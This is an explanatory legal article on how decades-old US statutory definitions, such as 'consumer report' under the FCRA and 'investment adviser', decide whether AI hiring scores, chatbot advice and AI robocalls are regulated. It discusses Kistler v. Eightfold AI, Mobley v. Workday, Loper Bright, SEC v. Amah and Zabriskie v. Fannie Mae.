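# How old legal definitions decide which AI outputs are regulated

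## Why do old legal definitions decide which AI outputs are regulated?

Many of the laws that bear on artificial intelligence (AI) are decades older than the technology, and a good number apply only to people or things that fit a defined term. In the United States, credit-reporting law covers a "consumer report", medical-device law covers a "device", and the law on investment advice covers an "investment adviser". Each term is a *definitional trigger*, meaning that the law's duties apply only when the facts fit the definition. Congress wrote these definitions with credit bureaus, medical instruments and investment counsellors in mind. Courts and regulators now have to decide whether the definitions also cover a score, a diagnosis or a stock tip from an AI model.

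For example, an employer might use another company's software to rate job applicants from 0 to 5 for likely success, and its recruiters might mostly read the applications with high ratings. Whether an applicant may see the rating and correct a mistake behind it depends largely on whether the rating is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970. Two job applicants argued that such ratings are consumer reports when they sued the software company Eightfold AI in January 2026; Eightfold denies that the Act covers it, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

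The applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), explain in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* what depends on whether the rating is a consumer report. If it is, the software company must follow reasonable procedures to make the rating as accurate as possible, show applicants on request what information it holds and where that came from, and investigate anything they dispute. The employer must disclose in a separate document that it will obtain a report, get the applicant's authorisation, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of its contents. If the rating is not a consumer report, the Act requires none of this, and the applicant may never learn that the rating existed.

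### The definition as a switch

Each condition in a legal definition is called an *element*, and the law applies only if the facts meet every element. Robert Plaze, then an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, gave the standard account for investment advisers in *The Regulation of Investment Advisers by The Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), an outline of his own views. Under that account, a person is an investment adviser only if they receive compensation, are in the business of giving advice or issuing reports, and give that advice about securities. A firm that meets only two of these elements owes none of the duties.

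An output can meet every element of a definition and still fall outside it, because most definitions have *exclusions*, clauses that remove things the definition would otherwise cover. The FCRA's definition of a consumer report, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, excludes a report that contains information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever makes the report. A bank can therefore tell another lender how its own customer repaid a loan without producing a consumer report. Because of the word "solely," the exclusion would not apply if the bank added something it had learned elsewhere. Exclusions can also have exceptions. This one generally doesn't apply when companies under common ownership share a consumer's medical information.

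The definition can matter so much that a company disputes nothing else. In *United States v. Cases More or Less of an Article of Device*, an appeal about a product called the Sensor Pad, the maker accepted that if the pad was a "device", it belonged in class III, the group that normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. It argued only that the pad was not a device. The FDA based its case on the word "diagnosis" in the definition.

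Legal definitions are often more complicated than a switch. Many offer alternatives, so a company can fail one branch and meet another. A communication can be a consumer report if someone used it to judge eligibility, expected to use it that way, or collected the information for that purpose. Some laws also set a second threshold for those who meet the definition. An investment adviser who need not register with the SEC avoids its record-keeping rules and examinations, Plaze notes, but still faces the Act's rules against fraud, whereas a person who falls under an exclusion is outside the whole Act. A product that falls outside one law may also be covered by another. For example, a product that works mainly through chemical action may count as a drug instead of a device.

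### Five kinds of element

The definitions in these laws are worded very differently, but they share five kinds of elements: who acts, what they do, what the content is about, for what purpose, and for whom. The table sorts phrases from three of the definitions. The wording for investment advisers comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, also in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The wording for devices comes from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as quoted in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*.

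| Kind of element | Consumer report | Investment adviser | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "by a consumer reporting agency" | "any person who, for compensation" | None: the definition describes an article, whoever makes it |
| What they do | "written, oral, or other communication of any information" | "engages in the business of advising others" | None: it is enough that the article is an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine" or similar |
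| What the content is about | "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" | "the value of securities" | "disease or other conditions" |
| For what purpose | "serving as a factor in establishing the consumer's eligibility" | None | "intended for use in the diagnosis" |
| For whom | "to third parties" (from the definition of the agency) | "others" | "man or other animals" |

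Whether a legal definition considers purpose affects which AI outputs it covers. The definition of an investment adviser doesn't require the advice to be meant for a particular use, so an AI company cannot escape it merely by having had some other use in mind. Whether a product is a device, however, depends largely on its purpose. The FDA advises makers to settle a product's *intended use*, the general purpose of the product or its function, before they ask whether it is a device.

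The deciding element is often who acts. In the Advisers Act a "person" is a human being or a company, so an AI model cannot itself be the investment adviser, though a company or individual behind it may be. Under the FCRA the actor must be a consumer reporting agency, which is roughly someone who, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties. An employer that writes its own rating program, feeds it only its own applicants' forms and keeps the ratings to itself furnishes nothing to third parties. Its ratings are therefore not consumer reports, even if they are identical to an outside company's ratings.

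The FCRA also defines the two terms by reference to each other. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, and an agency is someone who sets out to furnish consumer reports. Courts usually resolve this circularity by looking at what the company gathers and what it expects its customers to do with the result.

A few words can decide whether advice is about securities. According to Plaze, advice about coins or real estate is not advice about securities, but advice on whether to buy securities instead of coins is. An adviser or a chatbot could cross that line mid-sentence, although the company behind the chatbot would still have to meet the other elements of the legal definition.

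### Whether the law applies, who owes the duty, and who broke it

Arguments about AI and the law often conflate three questions: whether the law applies at all, who owes the duty, and whether that person or company breached it. The definitions that trigger a law matter for the first question.

In the hiring example, a court could decide that the rating is a consumer report without finding that anyone broke the law. The Act would then make the software company responsible for accuracy and disputes, and the employer responsible for notice and authorisation. The software company's duty is to follow reasonable procedures, so a mistaken rating does not by itself prove a breach. Even if the rating is accurate, the employer can still breach the Act by not telling the applicant that it would obtain a report, or by rejecting the applicant without first handing over a copy.

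It is harder to tell who owes the duty with AI than with a paper file, because more companies are involved in producing and using the output. The *developer* is the company that makes a model, and the *deployer* is the company or person that puts it to a particular use. These roles are fairly clear for Eightfold's rating software, which Eightfold builds and employers deploy. They are less clear for a *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many kinds of task and wasn't built for one regulated use. One company may train the model, a second may build a hiring product on top of it, and an employer may buy the product. None of the old definitions uses the words "developer" or "deployer", so each company has to check whether it is an agency, an adviser or the maker of a device.

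Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, and say that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Laws against job discrimination plainly cover hiring, but the early dispute was whether they bind a company that sells software to the employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) records that the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She let the case go on because she found it plausible that Workday was an "agent" of its customers, who may have delegated to it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

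### Statutes, regulations and guidance

The definitions above all come from *statutes*, which are laws passed by a legislature. Only the legislature can change their words. A *regulation* is a rule that a government agency makes under a power the legislature has given it, and it binds people much as a statute does. Sometimes that power lets the agency adjust what a statutory definition covers. For example, Congress allowed the SEC to exclude other persons from the term "investment adviser", by rule or order, if the definition was not meant to cover them.

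*Guidance* is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law. It does not bind the public as a regulation does, and the agency can usually withdraw it quickly. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of the agencies that enforce the FCRA, stated in guidance that companies that score workers for employers could be consumer reporting agencies. The Bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, according to the technology news site Built In. The definition in the statute did not change, and Kistler and Bhaumik still cite the 2024 guidance in their complaint. They can argue in court that the Bureau's reading was right, but they can no longer call it the Bureau's current view. The Supreme Court has changed its position in recent years on how much weight courts should give an agency's reading.

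An agency may also use *enforcement discretion*, stating that it will not enforce a rule against certain products the rule covers. The FDA comes close to this when it tells makers that it might not actively regulate low-risk products intended only for general wellness. Although this can feel the same to a company as falling outside the definition, it is much less secure because the agency can change its mind without asking Congress.

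### What each stage of a lawsuit settles

Many disputes about AI and old legal definitions are still in the courts, and news reports often make an early ruling sound like a verdict. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened and which law the defendant broke. These claims are allegations until someone proves them.

The defendant usually answers with a *motion to dismiss*, a request to end the case at once. In deciding it, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a violation, but does not have to accept the legal label that the plaintiff puts on them. This makes the motion important for a definitional trigger. If the judge dismisses the case because an element is missing even on the plaintiff's own account, that is a ruling on what the definition covers. If the judge lets the case go on, the defendant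 has not been found liable. The alleged facts *could* meet the definition, but the plaintiff still has to prove them.

The Workday case shows how long litigation can take. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in Northern California, granted part of the company's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, as Karasik, Maatman and Schaller reported in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. Another ruling on a motion to dismiss followed in June 2026, and lawyers at the firm Duane Morris noted that it was also not a final ruling on the merits.

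Most of these suits are *class actions*, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of a large group. The trial court must first certify the class, and to do so it must find, among other things, that the members' claims raise common questions of law or fact. For companies this can be the most expensive ruling in the case. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, even where the applicant cannot prove a loss. Few lawyers would take a case for one such sum, but for 10,000 applicants with one violation each, the total is $1 million to $10 million. Workday had reached this stage by November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify classes that it says could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined a related age claim. In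 its brief, Workday returns to the question of who owes the duty, describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

Many suits settle before trial, so no court decides whether the definition fits. If a case reaches judgment, the losing side can appeal, and a published opinion from a federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its region. Appeals courts also decide many cases by *summary order*, a short ruling without a full opinion. In the federal appeals court in New York, a summary order decides the case but sets no precedent, so another panel of the same court can read the same definition differently.

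## Who decides what an old definition means when the technology is new?

Federal courts decide what a definition in a federal statute means, and since June 2024 they have had to do so without deferring to the agency that enforces the law. For the previous forty years, the agency's interpretation often prevailed when the wording was unclear. The change matters for AI because Congress has seldom said whether a definition from 1940 or 1970 covers software that converses with people or scores them, and agencies have usually been the first to answer.

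### The end of deference

The older rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute about the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had read them to mean a whole plant, so a factory could add a more polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court accepted that reading and set a two-step test for later cases. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading from the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen.

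In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*. The case concerned a fisheries rule, but the reasoning applies to federal agencies generally because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how courts review agency actions. The Act tells the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that a judge who accepts an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable has not done so. In his view, every statute has one best meaning, however unclear the text, and the judge must find it. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) calls this the most important premise of the majority's reasoning.

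Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that many statutory phrases have several reasonable readings and that Congress had never chosen among them. One of her examples was whether a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law that the FDA administers. She doubted that many judges would feel confident answering that, whereas the FDA has scientists who could. Many AI questions are similar. For instance, whether a language model "evaluates" information about a consumer depends partly on what the law means by the word and partly on what the model does.

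Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, and some statutes do so explicitly. One labour law exempts certain home-care workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". The court then checks whether the agency stayed within its power and gave sound reasons. The SEC's power to exclude people from the term "investment adviser" looks like a similar grant. If the SEC used it to exempt some AI products, a challenger would probably have to show that the SEC had exceeded its power or reasoned badly, not just that a judge would have drawn the line elsewhere.

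### What an agency's view is still worth

An agency's reading of a law can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the majority in *Loper Bright* kept, the weight of that reading depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, and whether the reading fits what the agency said before and afterwards. The majority added that a reading may be especially useful if the agency issued it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since, and especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

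Agency views about AI do better on some parts of this test than others. No agency could have explained in 1970 how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied to a language model, so these views never gain weight from being long-standing. They can do better on expertise. The FDA, for example, knows a good deal about how diagnostic software fails. An agency that reverses itself after an election weakens both its old position and its new one, because the two conflict.

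The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 changed less for AI cases than it might seem. *Chevron* mostly covered formal rules made after public comment and formal decisions in individual cases, and rarely covered informal guidance. In 2025, the CFPB withdrew its credit-reporting guidance and the federal job-discrimination agency withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, but both documents would probably have had only *Skidmore* weight under the old rule too.

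### How judges read an old word

Without deference, much more depends on how judges ordinarily interpret statutes. They usually begin with what the words meant to an ordinary reader when Congress passed the law. The majority in *Loper Bright* repeated the principle that this meaning is "fixed at the time of enactment".

Reading an old law by its original meaning usually doesn't exclude new technology, because a general phrase can keep its meaning while more things come to fit it. The definition of a consumer report covers a "communication of any information", and those words fit a score from a neural network as easily as a typed letter from a credit bureau. Under this method, it is harder to extend a law in which Congress named a particular machine. So a good first question about any old definition is how general its words are.

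Judges also consider a law's purpose, the problem Congress was trying to solve. Purpose helps most when the words can be read two ways, but in AI cases both sides can usually appeal to it. A job applicant can argue that Congress wanted people to be able to correct secret files that kept them from getting work. The software company can answer that Congress was concerned with credit bureaus, which gathered gossip and sold it. Purpose is a weaker guide than text because a judge who relies on it too heavily may rewrite the definition.

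A third method applies to words that Congress borrowed from the *common law*, the law that judges have built up case by case. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), which concerned the word "employee" in a pensions statute, the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning keeps that meaning unless the statute indicates otherwise. The main example for AI is "agent", which the federal job-discrimination laws use without defining it.

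Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that this makes the claim that Workday was its customers' agent stronger than many lawyers assume. On Chang's account, the meaning of "agent" comes from the common law, not from the guidance the government withdrew, so the withdrawal doesn't weaken the claim. Chang is advocating a theory that Workday disputes, but the point about *Darden* applies to any common-law term that a statute leaves undefined. It doesn't apply to "consumer report" or "device", because Congress defined those terms itself.

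*Loper Bright* also gives defendants a reason to search older rulings for unacknowledged deference to agencies. Chang recounts that Workday argued an earlier decision allowing a certain kind of age claim by job applicants was no longer valid because it had relied on *Chevron*. Judge Lin replied that the earlier decision had not depended on deference. The Supreme Court had tried to limit such arguments by stating that its past rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law.

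### SEC v. Amah and the word "compensation"

An early case that tested these rules on one of the definitions in the previous section concerned an investment programme and did not involve AI. Evarist Amah raised money for the programme from members of his religion and sent them false reports of its results. One report, from June 2018, put the investments at $439,751, but the account had held about $10,000 two months before the date of those figures.

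The SEC sued Amah under three securities laws, and the trial court found him liable under all of them without a trial. Two forbid fraud by anyone selling securities. The third, the Investment Advisers Act, applied only if Amah was an "investment adviser", and the dispute was over whether he gave advice "for compensation".

The trial court found no proof that the investors Amah misled had paid him or that he expected them to, and it was unclear whether any other client had ever paid him. The court still held that he was an adviser. It decided that he had expected payment from some other clients, and that expecting payment was enough. It then quoted a 2011 SEC release under which a person who becomes an adviser through one paying client is an adviser to all clients, including those who pay nothing.

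The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered this question in *SEC v. Amah* (2026). Amah had no lawyer and had not cited *Loper Bright*, but he had argued that the SEC's reading matched neither the words nor the purpose of the Advisers Act. The judges noted that the SEC and the trial court had both treated the agency's interpretation as authoritative without arguing that it was correct. They also knew of no decision on the point by their own court or the Supreme Court, although the Act was more than eighty years old. They set aside the finding under the Advisers Act and sent the question back to the trial court. They left in place the findings under the other two laws and two of the three civil penalties, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Must Bolster Arguments for 'Adviser' Liability in Fraud Case* (2026) reported.

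The Second Circuit expressly left open that a court reading the Act for itself might agree with the SEC. Lawyers at K&L Gates, writing in the National Law Review (*Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition*, 2026), pointed out that the trial court might still give the SEC's view *Skidmore* respect when it reconsiders the question. They also counted the ruling among the first to use *Loper Bright* as a defence against the SEC. Because the ruling is a summary order, other defendants can cite it but no court has to follow it.

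The unanswered question matters for AI because many companies charge some chatbot users and not others. If the SEC is right, charging some users could make a company that meets the rest of the definition an adviser to its free users too. On a narrower reading, the Act might not cover people who pay nothing.

### AI voices and a telephone law from 1991

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 forbids most calls to home telephones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed in advance. Congress defined neither term, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024). Once software could hold a spoken conversation, some in the industry argued that its calls were more like live calls from a person and needed no prior consent.

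The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, rejected that argument in February 2024. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) ruled that the 1991 wording covers current AI technologies that generate human voices, because no person is speaking. The ruling requires callers to have consent for AI calls but doesn't ban them. According to Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024), the Commission said it was confirming existing rules rather than making new ones, so the ruling took effect at once.

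A court reading the Act on its own would probably agree with the FCC that a fully synthetic voice is "artificial," because the word is general and a computer-made voice was artificial in the ordinary sense in 1991 too. A harder case would be a human salesperson whose accent is changed by software during the call. The FCC's reason doesn't obviously apply when a person is speaking, yet a machine partly produces the voice the listener hears. The Commission also limited its ruling to "current" technologies, which LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024) read as a hedge against future advances.

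When the FCC issued this ruling, trial courts in much of the country would have had to follow it. Under the Hobbs Act, only appeals courts can "determine the validity" of FCC orders. Seven federal appeals courts had concluded that trial judges must therefore accept the FCC's reading of the telephone law, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). For AI voices, this required more deference than *Chevron* did, because trial judges could not ask whether the FCC's reading was reasonable.

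The Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2025, by six votes to three, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.*, another case about the 1991 Act and a newer technology. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued over unwanted fax advertising, and the FCC had ruled that the ban did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court treated that ruling as binding and threw out the claims about online faxes, as *Another Crack in the Agency Armor* (2025) recounts. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that trial courts must interpret the statute independently while giving the agency's view appropriate respect, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

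The AI-voice ruling has the same legal form as the fax ruling, so a judge hearing a lawsuit about an AI call must now decide what "artificial" means, with the FCC's answer as one argument among others. If the judge disagrees with the FCC, the ruling stays in effect because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, the trial court decides only whether the defendant in front of it is liable. The FCC could keep applying its ruling while a court in one district declines to follow it, and a company that makes AI calls nationwide would have to plan for both.

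The loss of deference doesn't consistently favour business. Amah, the defendant, gained from it because the SEC had read its statute broadly, while the plaintiff in *McLaughlin* gained because the FCC had read its statute narrowly. Which side gains in an AI case will depend on whether the agency had read its statute broadly or narrowly.

### Steadier or less predictable?

The majority in *Loper Bright* argued that its rule would make the law steadier. Under *Chevron* an agency could replace one reasonable reading with another, and courts had to accept each. Roberts wrote that this left people "in an eternal fog of uncertainty". Recent AI guidance gives his argument some support. The CFPB withdrew its reading of the credit-reporting law less than a year after issuing it, and a company that had rebuilt its product around that reading would have wasted much of the effort. Once an appeals court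 has ruled on what "consumer report" covers, a new president can't undo the ruling by appointing a new director.

Kagan expected judges to disagree with one another more often. She cited a study by the law professors Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker, who found that judges agreed more, and split less along partisan lines, when they applied *Chevron* than when they interpreted a statute without deferring to an agency. The majority replied that this was hardly surprising, since judges who reach *Chevron*'s second step tend to agree that the agency wins. That is a fair point about the study, but it doesn't answer her worry, because agreement is useful to a company that wants to know whether its product is legal, whatever the reason for it. Kagan also expected judges to argue about how much "respect" an agency deserves as much as they had argued about ambiguity. She named the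 rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters she expected courts to take over.

For AI, Kagan looks right about the next several years and Roberts may be right later. Only the Supreme Court or a precedential appeals court opinion can settle what a definition means, and few of the old definitions have such a ruling on AI. These rulings can be slow to arrive. When the Second Circuit decided *Amah*, it still had no precedent on "compensation" after more than eighty years, and its summary order did not set one. Meanwhile, trial judges in different districts can read the same word differently, and litigants may be quick to ask them to. According to the Law360 page on *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corporation*, Macy's cited that decision against the Labor Department in a health insurance case less than three weeks after it came out.

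Even a settled meaning would not make enforcement steady. Courts interpret a definition only when somebody brings a case, and the laws differ on who can bring one. Job applicants can sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act whatever the CFPB thinks, so judges can rule on what "consumer report" means under any administration. Patients can't sue to enforce the federal law on medical devices. If the FDA decides to leave a piece of health software alone, a court may never consider whether it is a "device", and in practice the agency will decide the matter for as long as it holds that view.

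## When is an AI score about a person a "consumer report"?

Congress defined a consumer report in the FCRA so broadly that many AI scores about people fit most of the definition. But a score counts only if it comes from a consumer reporting agency, so the dispute is usually about whether the company behind the score is one. Companies that sell scoring software say they supply a tool and their customers do the scoring.

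### What the score is about and what it is for

The definition begins with a "written, oral, or other communication of any information". A score on a recruiter's screen is plainly a communication. The Act has never covered only hard facts, so a prediction may count as "information" even though nobody can yet know whether the applicant would do well in the job. *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (ZwillGen, 2026) explains that courts have long applied the Act to investigative reports containing opinions and accounts of a person's reputation, and sometimes to evaluations and predictions. The article argues that a score doesn't fall outside the Act merely because an algorithm produced it.

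The information must also bear on at least one of seven things: a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The list doesn't name skills or work history, so a job applicant would probably rely on "personal characteristics". A score for how well a candidate fits a job still seems to meet this test, because half of the match is information about the person. A supplier can object that its score is about fit. Eightfold, for example, describes its rating as a match between a candidate and a job's requirements and "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". Some outputs are more clearly about the person. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the people suing Eightfold allege that its software labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert".

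The last element is that the score is used, or expected to be used, as a factor in deciding whether a person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. It is also enough that the information was collected for that purpose. A score can therefore be a consumer report even if a recruiter makes the final choice, or ignores a score that was expected to be used. The same model output would normally not be a consumer report if a company made it only to choose which advertisement to show someone.

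The Act's definition of "employment purposes" includes promotion, reassignment and keeping a job as well as hiring. If an employer buys an outside company's AI ratings of its existing staff to help decide whom to lay off, those ratings can therefore be consumer reports too.

The exclusion for information "solely" about a firm's own "transactions or experiences" with a consumer is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a bank's model rates how reliably a customer has repaid, using only the bank's records of that customer, and the bank passes the rating to another lender. The bank could claim the exclusion because the facts are its own. But if the model learned from data on other banks' customers what late payments predict, the rating also reflects that data, which the word "solely" may rule out. The statute doesn't address how to treat what a model learned in training.

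A hiring-software company would struggle to use the exclusion for a score based on a résumé, because the jobs on the résumé were with other firms. It would have a better argument if its software interviewed the applicant and the company reported only on that conversation.

### Who makes the score

The fee and regularity requirements are the easiest parts of the definition of a consumer reporting agency to apply. A company that employers pay to rate applicants every day meets both, but a manager who once asks a chatbot about a candidate does not.

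The phrase "assembling or evaluating" covers companies that do either, so a company that gathers no information itself and only rates what an employer provides may still be evaluating information. The software company argues that the employer does the evaluating, using the software as an accountant uses a spreadsheet. If that is right, the company isn't a consumer reporting agency, however much its software affects people's careers.

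The words "purpose" and "third parties" require that the company intend to supply reports and that someone separate from it receive them. A company can argue that its program is part of the employer's own hiring system, so a score never passes from one party to another.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, and Sruti Bhaumik has more than ten in project management. Both applied for jobs at large companies, including PayPal and Microsoft, through web pages that Eightfold operated. Microsoft sent Bhaumik an automated rejection two days after she applied for a post in "Responsible AI". None of these applications led to an interview. Kistler and Bhaumik don't claim to have seen their ratings, so they cannot yet show that a rating kept either of them from getting a job.

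They describe the "Match Score" mostly from Eightfold's own publications. First, a language model compares the job description with the applicant's résumé. It can detect, for instance, that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities. The software then calculates how well the person's skills and seniority fit, what job titles they are likely to hold in future, how likely they are to join a company of that kind, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and strong performers in the same role. It combines these into one prediction, using a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. The result is a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, that ranks applicants.

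The applicants have weaker evidence about what Eightfold collects. They cite its privacy policy, which covers professional data from outside sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, as well as inferences about a person's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". But a privacy policy shows only what a company allows itself to collect, not what went into a particular score. The applicants also allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold gathered their own social media profiles, location data and records of their online activity, which means they believe this but don't yet have direct proof.

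Their federal claim doesn't depend on whether the scores were accurate. They say that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting each employer to certify that it was meeting its own duties to applicants, and failed to tell employers about their duties under the Act. Two further claims, for California residents only, rest on the state's 1975 law on investigative consumer reports and its unfair competition law. Unlike the applicants suing Workday, they don't need to show that the software discriminates, as the National Law Review noted, or that Eightfold was the employers' agent.

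Eightfold told the press that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". That description could also cover public LinkedIn profiles, which candidates share intentionally. In its April 2026 motion to dismiss, the company argued that the Act doesn't reach software that analyses what applicants submit and that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use, MLex reported. In its July reply, Eightfold also denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and called the Act "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

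The denial about outside sources may not help Eightfold at this stage, because the judge must take the complaint's facts as true. The legal argument about internal use could still end the case. The court had not yet decided whether to accept the applicants' theory when Mills (2026) reviewed the lawsuit on 1 October in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

The judge in the Eightfold AI lawsuit must decide whether the Act's existing words fit, and dismissing the claim would also answer that question. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide how far a developer's responsibility extends, and that a decades-old law is the wrong way to settle it. But the Congress that passed the Act was familiar with computers. One member warned in 1970 that people's lives could become "blips" in "a stolid and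 unthinking machine" that might make them unemployable.

### The mortgage software in Zabriskie

Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court. Eightfold moved the case to the federal trial court in Northern California, on 2 March 2026 according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. The move matters because the federal court must follow published decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, one of which favoured a software supplier. A California state court could have disagreed with that decision.

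That decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The Federal National Mortgage Association, known as Fannie Mae, is a company created by Congress that buys home loans from lenders. It licenses a program called Desktop Underwriter. A lender enters details of the borrower and the property, usually imports credit reports it has bought from the credit bureaus, and receives a report on whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan.

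Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had sold a previous home for less than they owed on it, with the lender's agreement. Fannie Mae would buy a loan to borrowers two years after such a sale, but they had to wait seven years after a foreclosure. When the couple later tried to refinance, three of the eight reports that lenders obtained wrongly listed a recent foreclosure. The credit bureaus had no code for the kind of sale the Zabriskies had made, and Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat one ambiguous code as a sign of foreclosure. The trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, and a jury awarded the couple $30,000.

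The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one, then changed its reasons. In its first opinion, from January 2019, the majority held that lenders, not Fannie Mae, did the assembling and evaluating, because when someone uses a tool to do something, "the tool's maker is not" the one doing it. That would strongly favor AI suppliers, but it is no longer the law. In October 2019 the judges replaced the opinion with one that drops this reasoning and assumes, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information.

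The amended opinion rests entirely on Fannie Mae's purpose. The majority held that an agency must specifically intend to provide consumer reports to third parties, and that Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders which loans it would buy. The Zabriskies argued that the court should judge purpose by the result, since some lenders were bound to use the reports to decide whom to lend to. They relied partly on the same court's ruling on a California law against force-feeding birds "for the purpose of" enlarging their livers. In that case, the court had disregarded the farmer's intent. The majority replied that a company can have intentions but a process such as force-feeding cannot.

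Judge Robert Lasnik disagreed about what Fannie Mae intended. The program could approve a loan as an acceptable risk and still mark it ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. Lasnik wrote that if Fannie Mae wanted only to announce what it would buy, the labels "eligible" and "ineligible" would have been enough.

### How Eightfold differs from Fannie Mae

| | Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter | Eightfold's Match Score |
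|---|---|---|
| Why the supplier provides it | To tell lenders which loans Fannie Mae itself would buy | To sell employers a way to rank their applicants |
| Where the information comes from | Lenders and credit bureaus | Applicants and employers, and allegedly outside websites too, which Eightfold denies |
| What the output adds | Nothing new about the borrower, according to the majority | A prediction about the applicant |
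| Special treatment by Congress | Fannie Mae's founding law has it deal with lenders, and the FCRA mentions it separately from agencies | None |

The difference in purpose matters most. Fannie Mae won because the program served one of Fannie Mae's own deals. Eightfold isn't the employer in the hiring decisions it informs, and employers pay it to help judge applicants, which is one of the uses the Act names.

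The applicants have the stronger argument on the question of purpose. Eightfold could reply that it intends to supply software, not "consumer reports". The Ninth Circuit quoted a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York that an agency must intend its information to be a consumer report. But in that case, Thomson Reuters had forbidden subscribers to use its database for job checks and had taken steps to stop them, whereas Eightfold markets its scores for hiring. A court is also unlikely to require a company to have had the statutory label in mind, since any company could then avoid the Act by not knowing what it says.

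Eightfold has a better chance on the question of who assembles and evaluates the information, because the Ninth Circuit has left it open. In 2011 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which then interpreted the Act, wrote that a company selling software to process credit reports is not an agency. Lasnik pointed out that this advice came from a 1997 staff letter that assumed the seller kept no connection to the information afterwards. He thought Fannie Mae was different because it ran the program on its own network, lenders could reach the program only online, and the licence made Fannie Mae the lender's agent for obtaining credit data. He compared Fannie Mae to a company that uses its own laser measuring device and sells customers the measurements.

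Much of that could describe Eightfold, whose website the applicants used to apply. Kistler and Bhaumik also allege that the company keeps applicants' data and uses it to rate other people. But Lasnik relied partly on Fannie Mae's interest in the results, and Eightfold has no comparable interest in who gets hired. His opinion is a dissent, so the trial court may find it useful but need not follow it.

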